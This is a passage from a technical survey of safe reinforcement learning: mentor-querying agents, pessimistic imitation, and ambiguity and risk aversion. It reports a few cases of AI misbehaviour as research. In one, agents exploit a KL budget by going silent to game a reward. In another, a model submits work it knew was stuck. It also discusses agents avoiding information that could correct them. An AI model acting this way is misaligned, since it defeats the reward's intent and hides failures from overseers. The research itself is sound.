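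Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of asking can both approach 0 if the agent knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains the mentor's policy. The inputs must also not concentrate too heavily in a few places. (If an adversary chooses the inputs freely, the class has to satisfy a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension.) Their algorithm has two parts:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. On a small, random share of steps it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that gave a different answer. On other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights.
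2. Before acting on that policy, the agent checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks.

The first part limits the number of mistakes. The second limits what each one can cost, because an action the mentor chose nearby is at most $L$ times the distance worse than the right one. If $n$ numbers describe a situation and everything else stays fixed, the bounds are

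$$\text{regret} = O\big(T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}} \log T\big), \qquad \text{questions} = O\big(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}} \log T\big).$$

Some assumption about similarity is unavoidable. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues show that this is too demanding even when the mentor's policy class is simple. In the machine example, the agent can keep narrowing the range of possible cutoffs but may never find the exact one.

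### Earning reward as well

An agent that only avoids catastrophes may not be useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to agents that should get nearly as much reward as their mentors, in worlds where each action affects which situations come next. It compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches a permanently good state (Heaven) and the agent a permanently bad one (Hell), the difference in reward counts against the agent at every later step.

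The algorithm from the survival problem already achieves this. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behavior doesn't depend on them, and its guarantee holds simultaneously for all payoffs that satisfy local generalization. The proof can therefore use payoffs that measure how well the agent stays on the mentor's course. If the total risk of leaving that course is 1% over the whole run, the agent's expected reward at any step is at most about 1% below the mentor's.

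Total regret and the number of questions both grow at most as fast as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is only slightly slower than the run length $T$. To halve the bound on the rate of asking, the run must be 16 times as long if one number describes a situation ($n = 1$), and about 4 million times as long if ten numbers do. The agent has to collect answers from all over the space of situations, which grows exponentially with $n$. The paper suggests starting the agent with a record of the mentor's past decisions.

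The agent also needs a perfect way of measuring how unfamiliar a situation is. In the paper's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly treat the two spots as alike.

### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a guarantee that relies on different knowledge. Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor (the mentor) behaves. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent repeats these steps:

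1. It draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for it over a fixed interval.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise the advisor acts.
3. It updates its beliefs and drops hypotheses that have become very improbable.

This is a form of Thompson sampling, which would soon lead a dogmatic agent to break its restriction. The check in step 2 makes it safe, so the prior can be uniform, with no built-in pessimism.

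| | What the agent must know | What the mentor must do | What the agent approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | A class containing the mentor's policy, and which situations are similar | Survive, or the guarantee is worth little | The mentor's chance of survival |
| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* | The same | Earn good rewards, or the guarantee is worth little | The mentor's reward |
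| Kosoy | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Avoid all traps and sometimes act optimally | The best possible reward |

Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor because it learns to pick out the advisor's occasional best actions. It also needs less help in long runs. If the planning horizon becomes 16 times as long, Kosoy's bound on the number of questions only doubles, whereas the bound in *Safe Learning* grows 8-fold if one number describes each situation and about 14-fold if ten numbers do. However, Kosoy's regret bound grows faster than the number of hypotheses, and a million hypotheses multiply it by more than a billion. Kosoy's result also requires a world with finitely many states, while the other two results hold even if the agent never sees the same situation twice.

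### Agents that ask too late

These theorems assume that the agent can tell when it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption in CoinRun, a video game in which a character must reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test levels. The agent learned to run right, like the mouse that learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese, and in the test it often jumped over the coin. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

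The researchers tried seven signals for deciding when the agent should ask for help. Five measured how unsure the agent was about its next action. The other two came from an anomaly detector applied to either the raw image or the agent's internal representation of it. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared rewards at equal rates of asking.

Agents using any of the signals did better than agents that never asked. But those using the five action signals mostly asked after the character had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. Asking at random times worked significantly better than those five signals and about as well as the anomaly detector, probably because some random requests came early enough for the mentor to steer the character to the coin. In a world with traps, asking after the mistake would be useless.

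Trinh and colleagues trained two request policies directly on the test levels to find out how much better an agent could do. Both did far better than the other methods, and better than the mentor alone. The policy that received the image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's internal representation requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since running right was enough in training. A designer therefore can't rely on adding a request rule to a finished agent, because the agent may not represent the feature that should trigger a request.

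*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) reports a larger comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot arms. Each step under the expert's control reduced the agent's reward by a fraction of the average reward per step. At the largest penalty, an agent that left everything to the expert earned about zero. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability was again hard to beat. Policies for requesting help that were trained on the test conditions did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments, so the usual methods failed to find good policies that existed.

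The agents in this comparison had no expert during training. To choose between request policies, the team used the trained agent as the expert and a weaker version, trained on fewer tasks, as the novice. A designer could use the same arrangement to put mentors into training tasks without needing a real expert.

### Training language models to ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 300 database and software tasks. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a missing number or two contradictory instructions, and many became apparent only during the work. A model could fill a gap only by asking specifically about it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 86% to 17%. None of the four models tested, all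 from early 2026, solved more than 10% of the software tasks when they had to ask. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

The team then trained a smaller model on 120 tasks. The model received 0.3 for each question that hit a gap, lost 0.1 for each useless one, and at the end received the share of gaps it had filled. In a task with four gaps, a hit is therefore worth 0.55, so asking a question raises the expected reward if its chance of hitting is above about 15%. The trained model asked more accurate questions, filled more gaps and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in software tasks, and vice versa. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports a similar benefit from rewarding well-timed clarifying questions, with a success rate 80% higher than the original model's.

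The transfer between domains is encouraging because it suggests that a model can learn a general habit of asking. But the trainers rewarded the questions themselves. A model that failed to ask lost some reward but did no irreversible damage, so the results do not show whether models would learn to ask from the consequences alone.

### Copying the mentor instead

Since questions take up a mentor's time, a designer might prefer the approach mentioned earlier, in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a model that predicts the mentor's actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* explains why this fails in new situations. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which is roughly how much evidence an observer would collect that the actions come from the agent and not the model. An agent that must keep this divergence small can't take actions to which the model assigns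 almost no probability. But in new situations, a careful Bayesian model assigns a probability that low to very few actions.

For any simple event that has never happened, each hypothesis about the mentor has a variant in which the mentor acts the same until the event and then pursues the agent's reward by any means. If the variant takes 20 more bits to describe, it starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Evidence from before the event can't change that ratio. The same is true of the punishing worlds in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof, but here the untested possibility makes the agent less safe. After the event, the agent can therefore switch to the ruthless policy for a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, however long it follows that policy.

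Collecting more data about the mentor hardly helps. The simplest event still to come gets more complicated over time, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

In another experiment in the paper, the agent played a teacher and Mixtral, a language model, played the student. The agent received more reward when a third model rated the student's replies as more positive. It had a budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for diverging from Mixtral's own predictions of what a teacher would write. The agents learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which gave half of the maximum reward. Starting the silence used most of the budget, but after that Mixtral itself predicted more silence.

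Another language model, acting as judge, rated plain Mixtral's teaching above the 20-nat agents' in 89% of comparisons. According to the paper, fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations probably has a teacher who responds this way, although 10 nats should roughly correspond to that rarity. The experiment shows that an agent can use a small budget to start a simple pattern that people would rarely produce. A silent teacher is harmless, though, and the experiment doesn't test whether the most rewarding policies are generally simple.

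The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor gives it. Suppose one model gives a 90% probability that the mentor will install an update and 10% that the mentor will keep the old software, while another gives 60% and 40%. The lowest values are 60% and 10%, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining 30% probability. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator, and no finite budget allows that action. An agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the real mentor, provided that the true model of the mentor is among the plausible ones. The paper describes the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do," whereas the old one ruled out only actions to which the model gave zero probability.

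The imitator's probability of asking approaches 0, and the sum of the cubed probabilities over all time is finite. A probability that falls as $t^{-0.34}$ satisfies this condition and still leads to about 14,000 questions in the first million steps. The imitator can ask rarely because its prior supplies knowledge about the mentor, as the policy class does in Plaut and colleagues' theorem. Nobody can compute the ideal imitator, and the paper leaves open how to approximate it with a neural network.

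### What the training tasks need

For meta-training to teach an agent when to ask, the tasks need an action that calls the mentor, a price for using it, and cases where acting alone is ruinous. The button from earlier shows how these work together. A safe button brings 1 coin and a dangerous one loses 99. Suppose a mentor knows which is which, presses only the safe ones and charges $c$ coins per question. If the agent gives a probability of $q$ to danger, pressing is worth $1 - 100q$ on average, refusing 0 and asking $1 - q - c$. Asking is the best choice when

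$$c < 99q \quad\text{and}\quad c < 1 - q.$$

If 1% of the tasks are dangerous and the warning sign is the same as before, $q$ is about 7.5% when the sign appears and 0.22% when it doesn't.

| Price of a question | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.22 coins | Always ask |
| 0.22 to 0.93 coins | Ask if the sign appears, otherwise press |
| Above 0.93 coins | Refuse if the sign appears, otherwise press |

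The agent learns to ask about everything if help is free in training, and never asks if help is too expensive. When help costs 0.5 coins, the agent earns an average of 0.74 coins per task, compared with 0.69 without a mentor. Reward clipping would again undo the caution, because at that price the agent would stop asking and press every button, even when it saw the sign.

The penalty for asking for help should reflect the value of the mentor's time in deployment, which varies widely. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues left the penalty out of their rewards for that reason. A designer could instead vary it between tasks and show it to the agent, which could then learn to ask more often when the penalty is low.

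The mentor's quality should vary as well. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent should defer when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's plus any loss from asking, which may not be when it is most uncertain. An agent trained only with perfect mentors has no reason to learn the difference between being uncertain and being better off deferring. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) compared methods for learning with an expert's help while making the expert worse in various ways. Each method did well in one type of task and failed predictably in others.

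Finally, answers have to carry over from one situation to another. If each answer applied to a single button, the agent would have to ask about every button, as in Plaut and colleagues' negative example. If similar buttons in a task usually behave alike, one answer can cover many of them, and the agent can learn to ask early and then act alone. The network has to learn which buttons count as similar, whereas the theorems assume a reliable measure of distance. If a dangerous button in deployment looks like the safe ones from training, the agent will press it without asking.

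## Training agents to avoid risk and unfamiliar situations

In deployment, an agent will encounter some buttons unlike any it saw in training. Many people would leave such a button alone just because it is unfamiliar, and a designer might want an agent to do the same. Economists distinguish two kinds of reluctance that could help. A risk-averse agent prefers less variable outcomes when it knows the probabilities. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers options with known probabilities to those with unknown ones. A Bayes-optimal agent has neither preference, so the designer has to change more than the mix of training tasks.

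### Why a Bayes-optimal agent is neutral

Suppose an agent can take 1 coin for certain or bet on a fair toss that pays 2 coins or nothing. Both options pay 1 coin on average, and a Bayes-optimal agent considers only the average, so it is indifferent. It refused dangerous buttons in the earlier examples because the possible loss was so large, not because the outcome was uncertain. A designer can make the agent risk-averse by setting the reward to the square root of the coins won in the whole task. The sure coin is then worth 1, and the toss is worth only about 0.71 on average.

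The agent doesn't avoid unknown probabilities either. Suppose machine A pays a coin on half of its pulls, and machine B's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A single pull of either machine is worth half a coin on average. With two pulls, starting with B brings an average of 1.08 coins in total instead of 1, because the agent can stay with B after a win and switch to A after a loss. An agent with time to learn therefore prefers to start with the unknown machine.

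### Ellsberg's urns

People often prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes two urns that each hold 100 red and black balls. The first has an unknown mix, and the second has 50 of each color. A player bets on a color and wins $100 by drawing it. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the second urn whether they were betting on red or black.

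No single set of probabilities explains both choices. Let $p$ be the probability that a ball from the first urn is red. Preferring the second urn for red means $p$ is below 1/2. Preferring it for black means $1-p$ is below 1/2, so $p$ must also be above 1/2. If an agent refused to bet on red because it believed the first urn was mostly black, it would be keen to bet on black.

Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio.

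| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People often preferred a bet on red to a bet on black, but preferred a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit these choices either, because adding yellow to both bets should not reverse the preference.

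The last column suggests an explanation. The agent keeps a set $\Delta$ of priors instead of one, works out the average reward of an option under each of them, and judges the option by the lowest result:

$$Q(a) = \min_{P \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_P[\,r \mid a\,].$$

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent applies a similar rule to its list of plausible worlds. The rule assumes the worst plausible probabilities, not the worst payoff. An agent that considered only the worst payoff would be indifferent between the bets in the table, since each can pay nothing. Ellsberg also pointed out that minimizing worst-case regret does not lead to these choices, so the regret-based training methods described earlier would not make an agent ambiguity-averse in this sense.

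Ordinary meta-training gives an agent a single prior. Ellsberg found that many people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with an unknown ratio, whichever color wins. No mix of training urns can produce this preference if the contents of each urn are fixed before the bet, because under any single prior the unknown urn is at least as good a bet for one of the two colors. A mix of tasks can teach an agent to avoid a danger that the tasks contain, such as a button with a warning sign, but it can't teach a general reluctance to act on unknown odds.

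A single prior helps even less with things the training tasks leave out. It gives them zero probability, which no evidence can raise, and the training score never constrained how the network reacts to them.

Not everyone is averse to ambiguity in the way Ellsberg described. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets. One asset had a known 1/3 chance of paying, and the other two had unknown chances that added up to 2/3. On average, people were only mildly ambiguity-averse. For 43% of them, a model with ambiguity aversion fitted better, while for 45%, a model with a single set of probabilities did.

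Language models seem even more averse to ambiguity than people. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested nearly always chose a 50/50 gamble over an urn with an unspecified mix of balls, far more consistently than people do. This choice is Ellsberg's famous problem, so the models may be repeating a familiar answer. A choice about urns in a text prompt is also weak evidence about how a model would treat an unfamiliar button.

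### Turning luck against the agent

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, changed the meta-training procedure to produce both attitudes. To instill an attitude to risk, they made the outcomes in training depend on the agent's own estimates of what those outcomes were worth. If $T(o \mid a)$ is the ordinary probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$, and $\hat V(o)$ is the agent's current estimate of the outcome's value, the training environment uses

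$$\rho(o \mid a) = \frac{1}{Z}\; T(o \mid a)\; e^{\beta \hat V(o)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. When β is negative, outcomes that the agent values highly become rarer and outcomes that it values little become more common. A positive β does the reverse, and β = 0 changes nothing. An agent that learns from these outcomes comes to value an action at about

$$\hat Q(a) \approx \mathbb{E}[\hat V(o)] + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat V(o)],$$

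with the average and the variance taken under the ordinary probabilities. A negative β therefore makes the agent subtract something for variability, which is risk aversion.

For example, an urn with five green marbles worth 1 coin each and five red ones that cost 1 coin each has an average payoff of 0 and a variance of 1. With β = −0.1, the agent values the urn at about −0.1, as the approximation predicts. With β = −1, the approximation gives −1, but the exact value is −0.76. At β = −1, the agent would need nine of the ten marbles to be green before it preferred the urn to a certain 0, whereas a neutral agent would need six.

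Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their method on urns of this kind, which could also contain white marbles worth nothing. The agent saw the contents of two urns and chose one. In the test, one urn held only white marbles and the other could hold any of the 66 possible mixes of ten marbles in three colors. They trained five agents for each setting of β. With β = −1, the agents chose the white urn most of the time. As β rose, they gambled more, especially on the most variable urns. With β = 0, they were close to risk-neutral.

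In another version, the agents had 20 draws and saw only the marbles they drew. Those with β at or below 0 always began with the urn whose marbles were all the same color, which is sensible because one draw reveals everything in it.

The right β depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose each press of a button gains 1 coin but has a small chance of losing 99. A neutral agent presses if that chance is below 1%. With β = −0.01, the threshold drops to about 0.37%. With β = −1, it is about 4 in $10^{46}$ under the formula, so the agent would effectively never press. In practice, Grau-Moya and colleagues drew ten ordinary outcomes at each step and picked one of them according to its weight. This can make a rare disaster at most about ten times as likely, so the threshold can't fall much below 0.1%. Conditional value at risk places a similar limit on its imaginary adversary.

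The method also affects only chance outcomes within a task, because the trainer draws the task in the ordinary way and then resamples what happens in it. If the task fixes whether a button is safe or dangerous, all ten outcomes are the same and the resampling changes nothing. An agent trained this way could be wary of gambling and still press every unfamiliar button.

### Learning from disagreement

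For ambiguity, the agent needs a sign that it is out of its depth. Grau-Moya and colleagues got one by training several networks and checking whether they agreed:

1. They trained 20 networks separately, from different random starting weights, on urns with white, green and red marbles. All 20 learned nearly the same estimates for these urns.
2. They froze these networks and trained a second policy on urns that could also contain blue marbles. This policy did not see the marbles. For each urn, it received the average of the 20 networks' estimates and their standard deviation, which measures how much they disagree.
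3. They tested the whole system on urns with yellow marbles, which neither the networks nor the second policy had ever met.

The blue marbles were worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 coins, depending on the experiment. The networks disagreed more about urns with more yellow marbles. The second policy increasingly avoided urns with yellow marbles if blue ones had cost it coins, and increasingly chose those urns if blue ones had paid well. Both colors appeared to this policy as disagreement between the networks, so it applied what it had learned about blue marbles to yellow ones.

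The researchers repeated the test in a small room with 20 marbles. The agent could see two squares in each direction and had 80 steps to collect marbles. The 20 networks trained on green and red marbles. The second policy also encountered blue marbles worth 1 or −1, and the test added gray ones. Over 200 random layouts, agents that had learned that blue marbles were good picked up more gray marbles than agents that had learned they were bad. The latter also collected slightly fewer green marbles because they had more obstacles to avoid.

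These agents still maximize their average reward, and the second policy's caution follows the same threshold rule as the button. So the designer is again choosing a mix of tasks, but this time the agent learns a general lesson about unfamiliar things. Such a policy could also make the choices that Ellsberg observed, because the networks may disagree about an unfamiliar urn whichever color pays.

Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that the lesson may not carry over if the second policy can see the situation itself. It could then learn that blue marbles are bad and ignore the disagreement, leaving it with no guidance about yellow ones. They therefore reduced the 20 estimates in the urn experiments to two numbers per action. But a policy that sees only disagreement can't learn that unfamiliar things are harmless in a toy shop and dangerous in a chemical plant. The researchers left combining context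 with reliable caution to future work. In the room experiment, the second policy received all 20 estimates, so it may have had some chance to identify the colors.

A new color was also an easy kind of novelty to detect. Each color had its own input to the networks, and the yellow input was always zero in the first stage of training. Training therefore gave no signal to change the weights attached to that input from their random starting values, so the networks were almost certain to disagree when yellow appeared. A new object in a photograph is harder to detect because it shares edges and shapes with familiar objects, and 20 networks might all make the same mistake about it.

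### Planning for the least favorable network

*Learning to be cautious* tests disagreement on images. The agent learns to label handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. An eleventh action, which represents asking for help, always gives a reward of 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent faces pictures of clothing, for which no label is correct. A single network that picks the action with the highest predicted reward asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. It had learned that one of the labels usually gives a reward of 1, and it chose a label whenever its prediction for any of the ten was higher than its prediction for asking for help.

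The cautious version starts with 2,000 networks trained to predict rewards, each from different random starting weights. In a method called *k*-of-*N*, the agent draws *N* of the networks, finds the *k* under which its current policy does worst, improves the policy for those *k*, and repeats this 100 times with other networks. When *k* equals *N*, this is ordinary averaging. With 1-of-20, the agent improves its policy for the least favorable of 20 networks, which approximates conditional value at risk for the worst 5%. All of the networks predict a reward of 0.25 for asking for help, but their predictions differ on which label fits a boot, so asking for help has the highest predicted reward in the worst case.

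Unlike Grau-Moya and colleagues' second policy, this agent never experiences a loss from anything unfamiliar. Its caution comes from the planning rule, and nobody has to tell it which action is safe.

The 1-of-20 policy chose help on 29% of clothing pictures when the researchers optimized it over all the pictures together, and on 89% when they optimized it for each picture separately. A network that makes a policy do badly on one picture may make it do well on others, so the worst case for the whole collection is milder than the worst cases for single pictures. Using one worst world for a whole plan rather than a separate one for each step had a similar effect on the pessimistic agent.

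Caution did little harm on familiar images. Every policy labeled 96–99% of new digits correctly, and the most cautious ones asked for help on at most 2% of them. On handwritten letters, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help 68% of the time when optimized for single images. The letters it labeled without asking mostly resembled digits, such as *o*, *s* and *z*. This is reasonable for letters, but the agent would likewise not ask for help with a danger that looked like something familiar.

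A second version removed the help action and made the stakes depend on the label. A correct label for the digit $a$ now earned $a+1$, and a wrong one lost $(a+2)/9$. A random guess loses 0.1 on average whichever label the agent picks, but the possible gains and losses are much larger for 9 than for 0. On clothing pictures, the more cautious policies moved toward the low labels, although no label was safe in itself. In a third version, a signal showed whether help was available. The cautious policies often chose help when it was available. When it wasn't, they never chose it and moved toward low labels instead. An agent can therefore discover cautious actions that its designer did not mark and that change with the situation.

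The agent can act cautiously only if it knows its safe option well. With some noise in the rewards and only 1% of the digits to learn from, the method no longer made the agent cautious, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help always earned about the same reward. With 10% of the digits, the effect returned and was stronger than with all of them. Training tasks should therefore give an agent plenty of experience with its safe option.

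The last test was a simple driving game with a two-lane road between two ditches. The car earned a reward of 1 for each space forward, lost 2 for each space in a ditch, and lost twice the car's speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also appeared on the road in the new situation. Policies that relied on average predictions almost always drove at full speed, since fast driving on the road had always earned a high reward. The cautious policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some of the networks had generalized from obstacles in the ditch to obstacles anywhere, and the planning rule gave those networks more influence.

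This is good evidence that disagreement can be useful beyond colored marbles. However, the agent knew exactly how its actions would move the car and was unsure only about rewards. It also worked out a new policy after seeing the new situation, which a meta-trained agent with fixed weights would have to do from memory. The driving game was small enough for the agent to evaluate its policy exactly in every state.

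### Hypotheses without weights

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy and a coauthor introduced in 2020, the worst-case rule is part of the agent's beliefs. The agent can assign probabilities to some possibilities and not to others. It averages over the possibilities that have probabilities and assumes the worst about the rest.

The agent's hypotheses can also be incomplete. For example, "this machine pays on at least 40% of pulls" describes a whole set of worlds, including many that the agent could never describe in full. The agent then doesn't need a model of the true world, as long as one of its partial descriptions is true of that world. This gets around the limits of a single prior, though a danger that violates every description would still surprise the agent.

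*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, for small problems. In the main test, one slot machine pays a coin on 70% of pulls and another on 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, but not safe ones, each pull of the better machine also has a small chance of losing 1,000 coins. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which machine is better, but not to whether the world is safe or risky. The paper compares it with Bayesian agents that start with a 99% or a 1% probability of a risky world. Regret is again measured against the best policy for the true world.

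| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The two agents did equally well in the mostly risky worlds when the Bayesian agent's prior was right. When that prior was badly wrong, the Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in about two thirds of runs. Thompson sampling hardly helped, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

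The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped machine. At that rate, a few harmless pulls give little evidence about whether the world is risky, so the Bayesian agent typically discovered the risk through the catastrophe itself.

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had about 100 times the Bayesian agent's median regret, because it used the worse machine on nearly every pull. The Bayesian agent also did better there on average, even counting its rare catastrophes.

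The comparison also favored the infra-Bayesian agent because the Bayesian agent's prior on a risky world was only 1%. The better machine is worth $0.7 - 10q$ per pull to a Bayesian agent that assigns probability $q$ to a risky world, where each pull has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 coins. The other machine is worth 0.3, so the agent avoids the better machine whenever $q$ is above 4%. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 5% would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one, and a trainer could try to instill that prior by making 5% of the tasks risky. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't require anyone to choose this number, but someone still has to include the risky worlds in its set.

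A second test has the same weakness. At every step, one machine's chance of paying could change between 30% and 70%, and the other's between 40% and 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme case, and some chose the first machine. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second. They add that their agent would keep choosing the second machine even if the first repeatedly paid more, because an opponent could be making the first look attractive.

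Theorists have begun to work out when such agents can learn. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves bounds on regret for bandit problems with sets of probabilities, but leaves the extension to general reinforcement learning open. This work uses a lower standard than usual. As *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains, the agent is judged against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, so it can meet the standard and still miss much of the reward in a favorable environment. An agent that follows a worst-case rule may even stop learning, since the worst interpretation of any evidence is that it is uninformative. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) notes that earlier models had to assume informative evidence to avoid this result, and uses minimax regret instead.

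### Is it irrational to avoid the unknown?

Many economists consider ambiguity aversion a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that it looks reasonable in a single choice but leads to absurd behavior over several. One of their examples uses Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A player bets on red or black and wins $100 if the ball drawn is either that color or yellow.

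Before the draw, an ambiguity-averse player prefers betting on black or yellow, which has a known chance of 2/3, to betting on red or yellow, which might have a chance of only 1/3. If the player then learns that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red is at least 1/3 and the chance of black might be zero, so the player switches to red. A player who foresees this switch would rather not learn whether the ball is yellow, because the plan that includes switching guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning. The player might pay to avoid free information, which a Bayes-optimal agent would never do in this game. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also show that ambiguity-averse people who stick to their plans may let money they have already spent influence what they do next.

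Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that this is not an embarrassment. A theory of choice can have any two of three features, but not all three: it can allow every attitude to ambiguity, make choices depend only on what may still happen, or make people carry out their earlier plans. The player refuses the news to commit to the better plan, not out of dislike for information as such, and would lose nothing by listening if there were another way to commit.

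The dispute matters for AI agents because an agent that avoids information could be hard to correct. For example, it might decline to look at test results that could change its plans. But training can provide the commitment that the player lacks. If a trainer scores policies by their worst case over a complete task, the best policy is to bet on black even after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, so the agent has no reason to avoid the news. An agent that applies the worst-case rule afresh at every step lacks this commitment and can still have a reason to avoid information.

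The infra-Bayesian update is another solution. Each element of the agent's belief consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a scale factor $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. After an observation it changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big),$$

where $L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and $g$ is the total reward. The offset records what the agent would have earned in the histories that didn't happen. In the urn example, it adds the $100 for yellow, multiplied by the probability of yellow. Before the final rescaling, betting on black is then worth about $67 in every possible world, and betting on red is worth $33 in the worst one, so the agent keeps to its plan. In Siniscalchi's terms, it gives up the idea that choices should depend only on what may still happen.

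The objection mostly doesn't apply to the agents that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained to respond to disagreement, because those agents average over their experience with unfamiliar things. Their caution is reasonable if the unfamiliar things in training were about as dangerous as the ones they will meet later. Nobody can check this beforehand, but a designer can at least make the assumption deliberately.

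Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of Ellsberg's results offers one reason to make that assumption cautious. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet on an urn with hidden contents may have rigged it, so refusing such bets is a good habit. On their account, people carry this habit into experiments where nobody is cheating. Deployed agents, unlike the people in those experiments, do have opponents who can choose what they encounter.

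A trainer could teach this habit through tasks. Suppose that in 10% of the tasks with a hidden mix, an opponent removes every ball of the color the agent bet on, and that the two colors are otherwise equally likely. A bet on either color then wins 45% of the time, so a Bayes-optimal agent prefers the urn with 50 balls of each color whichever color it has to bet on. No mix of fixed urns could produce these choices. But the agent has only learned that urns with hidden contents are often rigged, which is one more known danger. It has learned nothing about objects that were in none of the tasks.

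## Learning to explore new tasks safely

An agent can crash a simulated car many times as it learns, but in the real world it has to learn a new task without doing much harm. Much research on safe exploration tries to limit safety violations from the start of training. A two-phase approach instead allows any number of violations in simulated training tasks, then limits the harm the agent may do when it learns a new task. In most of the designs below, the agent's caution comes mainly from a separate count of harm or from a rule that controls its choice of actions, although training on many tasks could in principle instill caution through a prior.

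### Counting harm separately from reward

A constrained Markov decision process is a task in which every action produces a cost as well as a reward, and the designer sets a budget $\delta$ for the total cost. The agent's aim is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \delta.$$

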